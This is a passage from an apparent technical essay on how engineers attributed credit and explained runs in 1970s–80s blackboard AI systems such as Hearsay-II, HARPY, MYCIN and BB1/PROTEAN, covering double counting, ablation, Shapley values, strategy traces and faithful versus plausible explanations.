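In *A Bayesian Blackboard for Information Fusion*, Sutton, Morrison and colleagues replace the ratings with a *Bayesian network*. Each node in the network is a proposition. Arrows run to it from its parents, the propositions that influence it, and a table gives its probability for every combination of the parents' values. Their prototype, AIID, interprets reports from simulated battles. It has 30 knowledge sources, each holding a small fragment of network, such as a model of how a unit behaves when it tries to outflank another.

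To post a fragment, AIID matches the fragment's nodes to nodes already on the blackboard, creates any that are missing, and then adds the fragment's arrows. If a node now has parents from both the fragment and the existing network, AIID has to merge two probability tables into one. An engineer chooses the merging method, such as noisy-or, for each type of node.

A network can prevent double counting if it includes the shared evidence. In the speech example, arrows run from the word to the segments, and from the segments to MOW's report and VERIFY's report. If the segments are right 70 percent of the time and both modules simply repeat what they indicate, the calculation gives 0.7 however many reports arrive. If an engineer instead draws separate arrows from the word to each report, the same calculation gives 0.845. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the result depends on whether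 someone knew about the shared segments.

Whether contributions stay separable depends on how the table combines them. Noisy-or stores a separate strength for each parent, so both 0.7s are still on record after they combine into a belief of 0.91. A general table stores no separate strengths. It has a row for each combination of parents, which means 32 rows for five yes-or-no parents.

AIID also has a way to measure what a single module adds. The program temporarily posts a knowledge source's fragment and calculates how far this reduces the uncertainty about the propositions that the user cares about. Sutton and colleagues propose this for scheduling, but the same figure could serve as a contribution score. It has the weakness described above: if two modules bring the same evidence, the one that posts first gets all the credit. (This is a form of overdetermination.)

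Large networks make the calculations too slow, so AIID limits how many knowledge sources run, and some knowledge sources delete old nodes that have little effect on current beliefs. Deleting nodes is reasonable for prediction but bad for attribution, because a belief can outlast the evidence that produced it. Knowledge sources can also change existing tables, so an engineer tracing a belief would need a log of old versions. Sutton and colleagues show the prototype at three moments in one battle, which demonstrates that it runs but not that its probabilities are accurate. They list how to combine evidence better as one of the main open questions.

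### When nobody knows how much the modules share

The other repairs leave open what to do when the dependence is unknown. Becker and Corkill argue that the program should then keep a range instead of choosing one number. The range is 0.8 to 0.985 for the three coin reports, and it would be 0.7 to 0.845 for two reports at 0.7.

The top of this range assumes that modules make errors independently. The true figure could be higher, because modules with very different methods might tend to fail at different times. If two modules were each right 70 percent of the time and never wrong together, any answer they agreed on would be right.

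Their second proposal is a model for studying a system offline. It represents each contribution as a node and adds nodes for the chance that a module's answer simply follows a neighbour's or comes straight from an earlier module. An engineer can then compare the confidence the system would report if it treated the contributions as independent with the confidence it should report.

Becker and Corkill ran the model on invented systems arranged as grids, with each module given a basic accuracy of 0.6. Even at 25 percent dependence, the reported confidence was off by about 10 percent. In a three-by-three grid with complete dependence, it was off by 57 percent. Dependence affected the answers much less. In grids two rows deep with 50 percent dependence, the share of answers that changed rose towards 8 percent as the grids grew wider. With complete dependence, no answers changed because all the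 modules agreed.

These figures depend on the chosen settings, and the error shrinks as the modules become more accurate. But they show that double counting can leave a system's answers unchanged while making its confidence in them far too high, so a test that counts only correct answers may miss the fault. The danger is greatest when the shared source is a faulty sensor with a high weight, because every module that reads it appears to confirm the others.

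The range shows how much the agreement might be worth, but not which module supplied what. The offline model does keep the contributions separate, and Becker and Corkill use it to raise the accuracy of one module at a time from 0.6 to 0.9 and see where the improvement helps most. The answer applies to the model, though, and is only as good as the engineer's estimates of accuracy and dependence.

Those estimates are hard to get because the number of possible dependencies grows exponentially with the number of modules, and in an open system some modules may not exist yet when the engineer builds the model. Becker and Corkill suggest measuring how often each module fails under specific conditions and using the results to narrow the range. In Hearsay-II, an engineer could have run MOW and VERIFY on recordings where SEG was known to have made mistakes. If both accepted the same wrong words, their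 agreement on other recordings would deserve little extra weight.

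## What did removing or replacing a module reveal?

Links and ratings describe the run that took place. To find out whether the answer depended on a module, an engineer has to remove or replace it and rerun the program on the same recordings.

Allen Newell, lead author of the 1971 report that set the goals of the DARPA speech programme, is usually credited with the name *ablation*. He used the term in a tutorial on speech understanding that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. In biology, ablation means removing part of an organism, often part of the brain, to learn what that part does. Newell borrowed the term because engineers can build every component of a program and still not know what each one adds to the whole. The method requires a program that still works in some form when a component is missing. If the program stops, the experiment shows little more than that the component was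 necessary.

Blackboard systems looked well suited to removing or replacing modules because their modules were independent. Erman and Lesser, who wanted to evaluate "the roles of the various knowledge sources", wrote that engineers could delete or replace modules as long as the remaining ones still covered the kinds of knowledge the problem required. In Hearsay-II, for example, SEG was the only module that produced segments of sound, so removing it would have left the others with nothing to work on.

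In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a review of the speech programs built at Carnegie Mellon, Reddy also mentions that engineers could remove Hearsay-II's knowledge sources to test their effectiveness. But the main comparisons that Erman and colleagues report involved replacing the program's strategy for choosing actions while keeping its knowledge the same. As late as 1988, Cohen and Howe complained in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* that AI researchers were wasting opportunities to learn from the expensive programs they built.

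### A tempting comparison in Hearsay-I

Hearsay-I, which the Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in June 1972, had three modules, one each for speech sounds, syntax and semantics. In a chess task, the semantic module used the board position to reject partial interpretations that made no sense.

| Hearsay-I's errors | Chess | Average over a wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong | 7% | 45% |
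| Sentences wrong | 21% | 69% |

The difference may not be due to the semantic module alone. Reddy presents chess as an example of a task for which the team had trained the program carefully, so the two columns differ in training as well as in subject. Measuring the module's contribution would mean running the same chess recordings with and without the module, changing nothing else.

### Changing the order of work in Hearsay-II

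The Hearsay-II team compared strategies in two experiments, counting a sentence as wrong unless every word was right.

| Experiment | Strategy | Sentences wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Highest priority first | 29% |
| Scheduling | No priorities | 48% |
| Direction of search | Outwards from promising word sequences | 33% |
| Direction of search | Left to right | 53% |

In the scheduling experiment, the version without priorities ran every condition program, then every action those programs had queued, and then started again. The normal scheduler made fewer errors and took less than half the processing time. This is good evidence that the order of actions mattered, but it doesn't show which part of the priority calculation was responsible, because the experiment removed all of it.

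The other experiment compared *island-driven* search, which works outwards from promising stretches of the recording, with left-to-right search. Counting only the sentences that both strategies got right, island-driven search took 70 percent as long.

Part of the 20-point gap between the two strategies may come from their starting points rather than their direction. Left-to-right search started from single words, while island-driven search normally started from word sequences, which were more reliable.

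Imposing left-to-right search affects three modules at once, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Erman and colleagues describe it as a trivial change to WORD-CTL, the module that sets quotas for words, but it also takes away most of the work of MOW and WORD-SEQ. If WORD-CTL sets goals only for the beginning of the recording, MOW proposes words only there, and WORD-SEQ has no words from the rest of the recording to join into sequences.

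The results of the two experiments can't be compared directly. The team warns that the experiments used different vocabularies, grammars, test sentences and stopping rules, and that the modules were at different stages of development. Even the normal strategy had an error rate of 29 percent in one experiment and 33 percent in the other, so the error rates of 53 percent for left-to-right search and 48 percent for having no priorities don't show that left-to-right search was worse. The normal strategy's improvements over these two alternatives shouldn't be added together either. Both alternatives made it harder for the program to start with its best evidence, so the improvements may largely overlap.

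Erman and colleagues don't give the number of sentences in either experiment. In a third experiment, which varied the vocabulary and grammar, they used 34 sentences. The share whose meaning the program got wrong rose from 5.9 percent with the easiest combination to 20.6 percent with the hardest, or from two sentences to seven. With so few sentences, each one accounts for about three percentage points.

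### Testing changes in combination

At the Stanford Research Institute, Paxton (1976), in *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control*, varied four choices together:

- whether to focus attention by inhibiting some of the alternatives or simply to take the best one next
- whether to work outwards from islands or from one end
- whether to check a word's context when setting priorities
- whether to match all words against the sound at once or only when the program called for them.

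With two options each, there are 16 combinations. Paxton tested every one on 60 simulated utterances, which makes 960 trials.

This design can detect *interactions*, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose that island-driven search reduced errors by ten points with context checks and by two points without them. An experiment run only with the checks, or only without them, would measure just one of these effects, and neither is the contribution of island-driven search in general. The weakness of Paxton's experiment is that its input was simulated, so the results could depend on how closely the simulated mistakes resembled those of a program processing real speech.

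The method also takes much more work as the number of design decisions grows. Reddy estimates that the designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 feasible options each, which gives between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Reddy argues that these decisions interact, so nobody can evaluate one outside a complete system.

### Why nobody could divide the credit for C2

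Hearsay-II's largest improvement came between two configurations of its modules. C1, the first complete configuration, ran in January 1976 and got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. Its replacement, C2, was ready that September and by the end of the year got 19 percent wrong with a vocabulary four times as large.

The improvement can't be attributed to any single module, because the team changed many things at once. C2 had a substantially different set of knowledge sources. It also processed the lower levels in a fixed order, whereas in earlier configurations actions at those levels competed to run next.

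Changes like these can depend on each other. If C1 had a poor word module and a scheduler that tended to ignore good words, a better word module alone might change nothing, because the scheduler would ignore its output, and a better scheduler alone might have no good words to choose. With both changes, the program would work. Someone testing each change by adding it alone to C1 would then conclude that it was worthless, while someone testing it by removing it alone from C2 would conclude that it was responsible for the entire gain.

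The team built intermediate configurations, but working out how much each change contributed would require running many of them on the same sentences. Even five separate changes give 32 combinations.

Looking back, Reddy believed that Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet the DARPA targets with the knowledge of speech sounds available by the end of the programme. If so, much of the credit for the progress goes to better acoustic knowledge and less to the redesigned blackboard. But this is a judgement, as Reddy does not report building such a system.

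A later change was easier to interpret. After September 1976, the team replaced POM, which proposed syllables, and MOW, which proposed words, with a single module called NOAH. NOAH was faster and more accurate than the pair on the same 1,011 words. This comparison doesn't show how much POM and MOW each contributed. Better word proposals also need not improve whole sentences by the same amount, because other modules were already recovering some of the words that MOW missed.

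### When another module can do the same work

MOW missed about a quarter of the spoken words, but PREDICT and VERIFY could recover some of them, as they did with "any" and "Feigenbaum".

The same fallback makes MOW's successes hard to measure. MOW did post "by". When PREDICT later listed eight words that could come before "Feigenbaum and Feldman", VERIFY found "by" already on the blackboard. If it had been missing, VERIFY could still have taken it from MOW's private store or checked its pronunciation against the sound. At that step, VERIFY accepted five other words that were not yet on the blackboard, so the program would probably have found "by" even if MOW had not produced it.

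Preventing VERIFY from creating new entries would not have removed "by" either, because MOW had already written it. The word disappears only if both routes are closed. This is overdetermination in a real run, and an engineer who tested one removal at a time would conclude that neither route mattered. (A similar problem arises in transformers, where later components can make up for one that has been removed, and in reruns of agent teams.)

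The result also depends on how much the engineer removes. The program would probably have recovered from losing MOW's entry for "by". If the engineer had removed MOW altogether, WORD-SEQ would have had no words from which to build its first sequences, and PREDICT no phrases to extend. A test that switched off whole modules would correctly show that MOW was essential for the sentence, but could mislead the engineer into thinking that its entry for "by" was essential too.

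Some dependencies don't correspond to a module. MOW and VERIFY both relied on WIZARD, which was not a knowledge source, so switching off the 13 knowledge sources in turn would never test WIZARD directly. Yet disabling it would damage both routes to "by".

Time limits also make removals harder to interpret. WIZARD could have matched every word in the vocabulary at every point in the recording, but POM and MOW quickly approximated the result. In principle, a program with unlimited time could do without this shortcut, but Hearsay-II stopped when it used up its allowance. Similarly, the word-pair table in WORD-SEQ approximated the full grammar with less than 1 percent of the processing, and PARSE later removed the ungrammatical sequences that the table let through. If PARSE had to do all the checking, the answers might stay the same but take much more processing, or the program might run out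 of time and fail.

Reddy considered speech understanding one of the few areas of AI where researchers had shown that extra knowledge made a program faster as well as more accurate. An ablation therefore needs to measure both accuracy and processing time.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

One response to overdetermination is to test modules in combination and average the results. Lloyd Shapley published a formula for this in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game.

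Let n be the number of modules, and let v(S) be the program's score when it has only the modules in the set S. The *Shapley value* of module i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out module i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of modules in S. The bracket on the right is the improvement from adding i to S. If the modules are added in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the modules in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average improvement from adding i over all possible orders.

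Take the two routes to "by" as the players: M is MOW's ability to post the word and V is VERIFY's ability to create it independently. The rest of the program stays in place. The score is 1 if "by" reaches the blackboard and 0 if it doesn't:

- with neither route, the score is 0
- with M alone, it is 1
- with V alone, it is 1
- with both, it is 1.

Removing M from the full program changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0, and so does removing V. The Shapley calculation gives a weight of ½ to each of the two orders in which the modules can be added. Adding M first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves the score at 1, so its value is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The same calculation gives V a value of ½, so the two shares add up to the full score of 1.

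This is more sensible than two zeros, but an equal share can have opposite causes. Compare this case with one in which the program needs both modules, as in the invented example of the word module and the scheduler:

| | Either module is enough | Both modules are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one module | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

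An engineer could not tell from the Shapley values alone whether it was safe to delete one of the modules. The scores for the separate combinations contain that information, but it is lost when they are averaged.

The shares also depend on which modules are listed as players. Suppose the engineer adds SEG to the list, without which neither route works. SEG completes a working combination whenever it arrives after at least one of the others, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its share is ⅔. M and V each complete one in only one order (SEG, M, V and SEG, V, M respectively), so each gets ⅙. The shares of M and V have fallen from ½ to ⅙, although the program and the recording are the same.

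An equal share also doesn't describe what happened in the actual run. MOW wrote "by" at step 5, and when VERIFY looked for the word at step 17, it was already there. VERIFY therefore gets half the credit for something it could have done but didn't need to do. This is a reasonable measure of how much the program could rely on each route, but an engineer would still need a record of which module wrote the entry. The share also doesn't show why the scheduler let MOW act first.

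Calculating the values exactly would also have been slow. Hearsay-II's 13 knowledge sources form 8,192 possible subsets. According to Erman and colleagues, the program needed about 60 million instructions for each second of speech, and its 23 test sentences averaged 2.6 seconds. On a computer that performs a million instructions per second, one run of the test would take about an hour, so testing every subset would take about 340 days if each took as long as the full program. Many subsets would fail immediately, which would shorten the total, and an engineer could estimate the values from a random sample of orders. But with only 23 sentences, small differences between modules would be unreliable.

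### HARPY did better without separate modules

HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon program from the same project, replaced the whole arrangement. It used the same signal measurements, segmentation, and task and grammar definitions as Hearsay-II. But before anyone spoke to it, a compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations of words and the rules for how sounds change between words into one network. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through it represented one way of pronouncing an allowed sentence.

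To recognise a recording, HARPY compared one segment at a time with the network, from left to right. After each segment, it kept the best-scoring path and any others that scored within a fixed margin of it. This method, *beam search*, keeps many paths when the scores are close and few when one path is clearly ahead. HARPY usually had to match only about 3 percent of the network's nodes.

The idea came partly from Dragon, an earlier program that the group demonstrated in 1974. Dragon also compiled its knowledge into a network, but it searched every path. It got an average of 51 percent of sentences wrong over a wide variety of tasks, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, but was 5 to 10 times slower. Reddy describes HARPY as combining the best features of Dragon and Hearsay-I with additional methods to make it fast and accurate.

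Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results of the DARPA programme, which also include HWIM and a program from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor measures how many words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number generally means a harder task. Processing is given in millions of instructions per second of speech.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Meaning wrong | Processing |
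|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and SDC had different tasks and much less restrictive grammars, so their higher error rates do not show that their modules were worse. Erman and colleagues consider HARPY and Hearsay-II directly comparable because they shared tasks and test data. HARPY's advantage is clearer in speed than in accuracy, because Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate represents only two sentences out of 22, and one fewer mistake would have brought it down to about HARPY's level. Reddy reports a higher rate for Hearsay-II on the simpler grammar, 16 percent, based on about 100 utterances from its training data.

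Erman and colleagues found it hard to determine why HARPY was more accurate, but they suggest a combination of three causes. HARPY could keep weak-looking partial sentences for longer, so it was less likely to discard the correct one. It had better rules for how sounds change where two words meet, an advantage they call an accident of the programs' histories. It had also received far more debugging and tuning.

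Hearsay-II and HARPY differed in all three causes at once, so the team could only guess how much each one mattered. Giving Hearsay-II HARPY's better rules for word boundaries would have tested the effect of that knowledge, and the team saw no major conceptual obstacle to doing so. Narrowing HARPY's beam would have shown how its accuracy depended on keeping more alternatives. An engineer could also have recompiled HARPY without its boundary rules, but could not have switched them off during a run, because the compiler had already merged them into the network.

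Tuning is much harder to isolate, because it consists of many small changes throughout a program. HARPY's tuning was also partly a result of its efficiency, because each test took less computing and the developers could run more of them. They had also settled HARPY's structure earlier, whereas the Hearsay-II team was still making major changes to its modules near the end of the project.

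## Why was a full trace of the run not an explanation?

Ablation compares one run of a program with another. To explain a single run, engineers could print its *trace*, the chronological record of what the modules did. But even a complete and accurate trace didn't always show why the program had acted as it did. Researchers complained that traces left out the program's strategy, that they were too long, and that people don't justify a conclusion by listing every step they took to reach it. The remedies they tried differ in how closely the explanations follow what the program did.

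### What MYCIN's rules left out

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, says that trace explanations originated in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s that identified infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was a system of IF-THEN rules, not a blackboard system, and it worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would establish it.

As a debugging aid, MYCIN could print an English version of the rule it was evaluating. This wasn't enough, so the developers had the program record the rules it used and gave users two commands for searching the record. When the program prompted a user for a fact, the user could enter WHY to see the chain of rules that had led to the question. The HOW command listed the rules behind a conclusion, much as an engineer could follow support links in a blackboard system.

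William Clancey later tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching and found that, contrary to his assumption, rules good enough for diagnosis were not good enough for students. The record showed which rules the program had applied, but not why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. In 1983 Clancey published an analysis of what was missing, using the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. He distinguished three roles for knowledge, which he called structure, strategy and support. Southwick matches them to three kinds of explanation, and adds the example of a program that identifies a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine.

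| Kind of explanation | Knowledge it needs | The tetracycline rule | The dead engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Structure | The rule links the patient's age to the choice of drug | The engine spluttered, and a rule links spluttering to the filter |
| Strategic | Strategy | Consider side effects before prescribing | Of three engine subsystems, the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there |
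| Deep | Support | Tetracycline discolours young children's teeth | A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor |

MYCIN needed only the child's age to apply the rule, not any information about teeth. A doctor needs the reason more than the program does, because if she knows that the danger is discoloured teeth, she can decide that a life-threatening infection is more important.

The record also contained much that had nothing to do with medicine. Southwick mentions rules for the program's bookkeeping, rules that only made it faster, and conditions that only improved its conversation with the user. All of these could appear in an explanation, along with variable names from the code.

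Hearsay-II's trace had a similar gap. At step 17 of the run described earlier, the program extended "Feigenbaum and Feldman", rated 85, and left "are Reddy", rated 91, for later. This was probably because the scheduler favored longer entries, but that preference was in its code, so the list of steps shows only the order of the two actions.

Designers can prepare deep explanations in advance. XPLAIN, which William Swartout described in 1981, generated an expert program from a model of the subject and recorded the facts and principles behind its parts. In *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, Chandrasekaran (1990) points out that a program's builders can include the justification for a piece of knowledge when they add that piece. They can't do the same for the steps and strategy of a run, because there are too many possible runs to prepare for. Preparing deep explanations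 in advance also limits their use for attribution, since they can show that a rule is sound without showing that the program used it.

A *strategic explanation* describes the plan behind the program's actions in a particular run, so the program has to store that plan in a form it can search. In NEOMYCIN, Clancey's redesign of MYCIN, the strategy consisted of tasks (goals and subgoals) and metarules (methods for carrying them out). If the program asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital, the user could ask why this was important. The program could answer that it was looking into her medical history to complete the diagnostic information.

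*Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, 1983) calls a strategic explanation concrete if it refers to the current problem and abstract if it gives a principle that also applies to other problems. NEOMYCIN could give abstract explanations because its strategy was separate from its medical knowledge. In MYCIN, the order of the rules determined much of the strategy, and users could not ask about that order because no rule mentioned it.

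### BB1 put the plan on a blackboard

Blackboard systems particularly needed strategic explanations because their modules ran in an order that nobody had fixed beforehand. In *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, a report on a 1987 meeting, Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues note that coherent control is critical for such a program to explain its actions satisfactorily. Even with good records, a program that jumps between unrelated tasks has no strategy to report.

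In 1985, Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University described BB1, a general framework for building blackboard systems. BB1 has a problem blackboard, where ordinary knowledge sources write parts of a solution, and a control blackboard, where control knowledge sources write decisions about what kinds of action to prefer. These decisions form a plan that changes during the run.

The control blackboard in the following example has three levels. A *strategy* is a general approach that lasts for many cycles. A *focus* favours a particular class of actions while it is active. A *heuristic* is a general rule for choosing between actions, such as preferring those that update the plan.

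Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe BB1's cycle in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*. BB1 runs the chosen action, which may change either blackboard. It then adds any newly triggered actions to the queue, rates everything in the queue against the current plan, and chooses the action with the highest rating. If the action just run changed the plan, the ratings in the same cycle reflect the change.

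Hearsay-II's blackboard held WORD-CTL's quotas, but its scheduler calculated priorities with a built-in procedure. Johnson and Hayes-Roth observe that Hearsay-II's designers built each method of control separately for speech. In BB1, the preferences the scheduler uses are blackboard entries, so an engineer can find out which control knowledge source wrote each one, what triggered it and when it stopped being active.

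The Stanford group wanted this partly for explanation. *Application of the BB1 blackboard control architecture to arrangement-assembly tasks* (Hayes-Roth, Johnson and colleagues, 1986) says that BB1 programs can explain their actions in terms of their strategy. Schulman and Hayes-Roth worked on ExAct, BB1's module for explaining actions. Johnson and Hayes-Roth cite a 1987 report by the same pair as a demonstration that BB1 was useful for explanation, and add that explanation relied critically on the control architecture.

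### Why PROTEAN anchored a helix

PROTEAN was a BB1 program that worked out the three-dimensional structure of proteins from experimental constraints, such as measurements of which parts lie close together. It used the ACCORD framework, which supplied a vocabulary for arranging objects. *Anchoring* a piece of the protein means finding the places where it could lie relative to a fixed piece. *Yoking* two pieces means applying the constraints between them, and *restricting* a piece means reducing a large set of possible locations by taking a sample.

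Johnson and Hayes-Roth follow the program's work on one protein, the lac-repressor headpiece. At cycle 0, a control knowledge source posted the strategy of building a single partial arrangement and a focus that favoured control actions. Further control actions filled in the plan. The program first changed the protein model at cycle 5, when it created an empty arrangement. At cycle 8 it posted a focus on adding the protein's main structures to the arrangement, and from cycle 9 it made a series of these additions.

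The system therefore worked on the plan in eight of the first nine cycles. Those cycles make the full trace even longer, but the focus from cycle 8 explains a series of later actions.

By cycle 27 the plan included two preferences, one for anchoring long, rigid pieces to helix 1 and one for yoking them together. The run continued as follows.

| Cycle | What PROTEAN did | Reason in the record |
|---|---|---|
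| 27 | Anchored helix 2 to helix 1 | This was the highest-rated action that could run, at 92 |
| 28–29 | Added two focuses to the plan | Helix 2 had too many possible locations, and a yoking action rated 196 could not run because helix 3 had no anchor |
| 30 | Anchored helix 3 to helix 1 | This action rated highest against the five active focuses |
| 31 | Removed the focus on giving helix 3 an anchor | Helix 3 had one |
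| 32 | Restricted helix 2 | This action rated highest against the remaining focuses |
| 33 | Removed the focus on restricting helix 2 | The number of locations had fallen |
| 34 | Yoked helices 2 and 3 | The preferences for anchoring and yoking gave this action the highest rating |

Suppose a biochemist asks why PROTEAN anchored helix 3 at cycle 30. It would be accurate but not very informative to answer that helix 3 was part of the arrangement, helix 1 was the arrangement's anchor, and constraints connected the two. Those conditions only allowed the action. The control blackboard supports a better answer, which is that PROTEAN had the goal of yoking helices 2 and 3 and could not do so until helix 3 had an anchor.

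ACCORD's vocabulary can also help explain a rating. In another of Johnson and Hayes-Roth's examples, the plan favours positioning pieces with strong constraints, and a pending action would anchor a loose coil. Anchoring is a kind of positioning, the coil is a piece of the right type, and the constraints are only moderately strong. An engineer can therefore see that the action fits the plan except for the strength of its constraints, which a priority number alone would not show.

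Putting a strategy on a blackboard makes it visible, but the strategy still needs some justification. The record shows that PROTEAN preferred long, rigid pieces, but not why. Readers have to supply the reason themselves, which is probably that such pieces narrow down the structure quickly. MYCIN's rules also lacked this kind of support.

Feigenbaum, Rosenbloom and Engelmore (1990), in *Knowledge-Based Systems Research*, report that PROTEAN partially assembled various proteins and, after an extension, reconstructed a known protein, cytochrome b562, at the atomic level. The constraints for that test came from the known structure, so the test was easier than starting from fresh laboratory data. Feigenbaum and colleagues include explaining actions among the aims of their blackboard research, but the results they summarise for BB1 are about representing knowledge, combining methods of reasoning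 and working in real time. They do not report any measure of how well BB1's explanations helped anyone.

The plan also had to be worth the computation it required. At the 1987 workshop, Alan Garvey presented experiments in which the benefits of control reasoning in PROTEAN outweighed its overhead. A designer who also wants explanations can therefore record the plan with little extra computation, since the program already needs it to run well. The experiments didn't test whether the explanations were right.

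### Did the scheduler follow the plan?

A recorded plan explains an action only if the plan influenced the choice of that action. Many programs could record a strategy for their users while their schedulers chose actions on some other basis. BB1 largely avoids this problem because its scheduler uses the plan to calculate its ratings.

An engineer could still check each choice if she had the plan as it stood at that cycle, the queue, the ratings, and a record of which actions could run. If the action that ran had the highest rating of those that could run, the plan accounts for the choice. If two actions tied for the highest rating, the plan accounts for narrowing the choice to those two, but something else broke the tie.

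The plan alone does not explain what PROTEAN did in cycle 27. PROTEAN gave yoking such high priority that it rated one yoking action at 196, but it ran an anchoring action rated 92 because the yoking action could not run yet. Someone who had only the plan would not know this and might conclude that the scheduler had not followed the plan.

At cycle 30, two parts of the plan could explain why PROTEAN anchored helix 3. Doing so removed the obstacle to yoking, but it also fitted the general preference for anchoring pieces to helix 1. PROTEAN might therefore have anchored helix 3 then even without the special focus. If so, this is another case of overdetermination, and the yoking explanation would be misleading about what made the difference, even though it describes the plan accurately.

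This case is easier to test than removing a module, because the focus is an entry on the control blackboard. An engineer could delete it from a saved copy and rate the same queue again. If anchoring helix 3 still came first, the focus made no difference at cycle 30. She would have to continue the run to find out whether it mattered later.

The same issue arises with programs that choose from a library of ready-made plans. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues present a framework for agents written in the language AgentSpeak(L), which have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, in *AgentSpeaX Explain Actually*. They argue that an explanation should account for what the agent did at run time, not what its abstract plans suggest it should have done. Their explanations therefore use the specific plans the agent carried out, along with its goals, its actions and the changes in its beliefs. For PROTEAN, an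 explanation of this kind would cite the focuses active at cycle 30, because a general description of how PROTEAN assembles proteins would fit nearly any action it took.

### Selecting from a trace

Even with the strategy included, a trace can be too long to use. Pavlin and Corkill (1984), in *Selective Abstraction of AI System Activity*, argue that AI systems had become so large and complex that tracing and explaining the activities behind a solution was no longer satisfactory. In their approach, the user supplies an *abstraction goal*, which determines what the shortened trace should emphasise, and the program selectively abstracts the chronological record to suit it. The method does not depend on the program's subject, and different goals can produce very different accounts from the same trace.

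The sonar program HASP/SIAP already selected events from its history, but its designers had chosen which events to scope in to suit one kind of user. With an abstraction goal, the person asking for an explanation makes that choice.

Hearsay-II's run on "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" can illustrate the idea. It had 39 steps, and a user might want to know how the program recovered the words that MOW had missed. One way to shorten the trace for her is this:

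1. Mark the steps that created or used "any" and "Feigenbaum".
2. Drop the steps that contributed to neither, such as the work on "Shaw and Marvin".
3. Combine small steps that served one purpose, so that PREDICT's proposal and VERIFY's check become "found a word".
4. Look for any remaining step whose cause has disappeared, and restore the cause or include it in a summary.

Another user might ask where the program spent its effort. The same trace then gives a different account.

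| The user's question | Shortened trace |
|---|---|
| How did the program recover the missing words? | It found "any" while extending "are", and "Feigenbaum" while extending "and Feldman". It then built a longer phrase around "Feigenbaum" and joined it to "are any". |
| Where did the steps go? | Six produced words and word sequences, 19 built phrases up to the complete sentence, and 11 tried alternatives afterwards. The other three removed rivals, accepted the sentence and produced the query. |

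Both accounts are accurate, and neither could replace the other. The first also leaves out WORD-CTL's quotas, which may have kept MOW from posting "any" even though it had found the word. An engineer who read only the shortened trace might try to improve MOW's matching when the quota was the problem.

A careful abstraction misleads mainly by leaving things out, which is fairly easy to correct if each summary still leads back to the original steps. Pavlin and Corkill describe their method only as a useful step towards an explanation facility, which would still have to turn the shorter trace into an answer to a question.

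A reader can shorten a BB1 trace by grouping actions under the focus that favoured them. For example, a single focus could replace the series of additions that began at cycle 9. This works best when the plan has one focus at a time. At cycle 30, five focuses contributed to the ratings, so an account organised around any one of them would leave out the other four.

The problem of long traces has returned with AI agents that use tools. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that uses an agent's traces to build an abstraction. The paper is concerned with assurance, because it is hard to be confident about what an agent will do when its behaviour develops over long runs and depends partly on chance.

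### Building a new argument

A plan or a shorter trace still follows the order in which the program found its answer, and that order can be a poor way to justify the answer. Mathematicians seldom present a proof by recounting their failed attempts. Michael Wick and William Thompson therefore proposed *reconstructive explanation*, in which a separate system builds a new line of reasoning for the user.

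Chandrasekaran describes a choice between "introspecting" and "concocting". A program that introspects examines the record of its own work, or the knowledge it used, and selects the parts that answer the question. A program that concocts builds an argument that makes the conclusion plausible, regardless of how the program reached it. Concocting is necessary when there is no record, and it can also help when the record contains little that the user needs or can understand.

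Fennel and Johannes's *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation* reports that Wick and Thompson required the explanation system to be able to solve the original problem itself. That makes it a second expert system, with its own knowledge. There is a practical argument for the extra work. Fennel and Johannes mention a suggestion that early interviews with experts yield knowledge better suited to explaining than to solving problems. If so, designers who put all of that knowledge into the problem solver would do better to use some of it for explanation.

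HARPY would have been a good candidate for a separate explanation system, because the trace of a run was only a path through its compiled network. Such a system could have explained the sentence HARPY recognized using the grammar and the pronunciation of each word.

But a new argument can misrepresent the run. Here is a reconstructed argument for Hearsay-II's sentence. The recording begins with "are". "Reddy" seems to be the best next word, but no continuation from it works, so the next word must be "any", followed by "by" and the two names.

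This is easy to follow, and the program did find all of these facts, but it had completed the sentence before it tried to extend "Reddy". The failure of "Reddy" helps explain why STOP accepted the sentence at the end, but that failure played no part in building the sentence. The program added "any" because it was the best word to put before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman".

A *faithful* explanation describes the process that produced the output, while a merely *plausible* one makes the output seem reasonable without describing that process. Reconstructive explanation is designed to produce a convincing argument, so the designer must add further requirements to make it faithful.

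### When a convincing argument misleads

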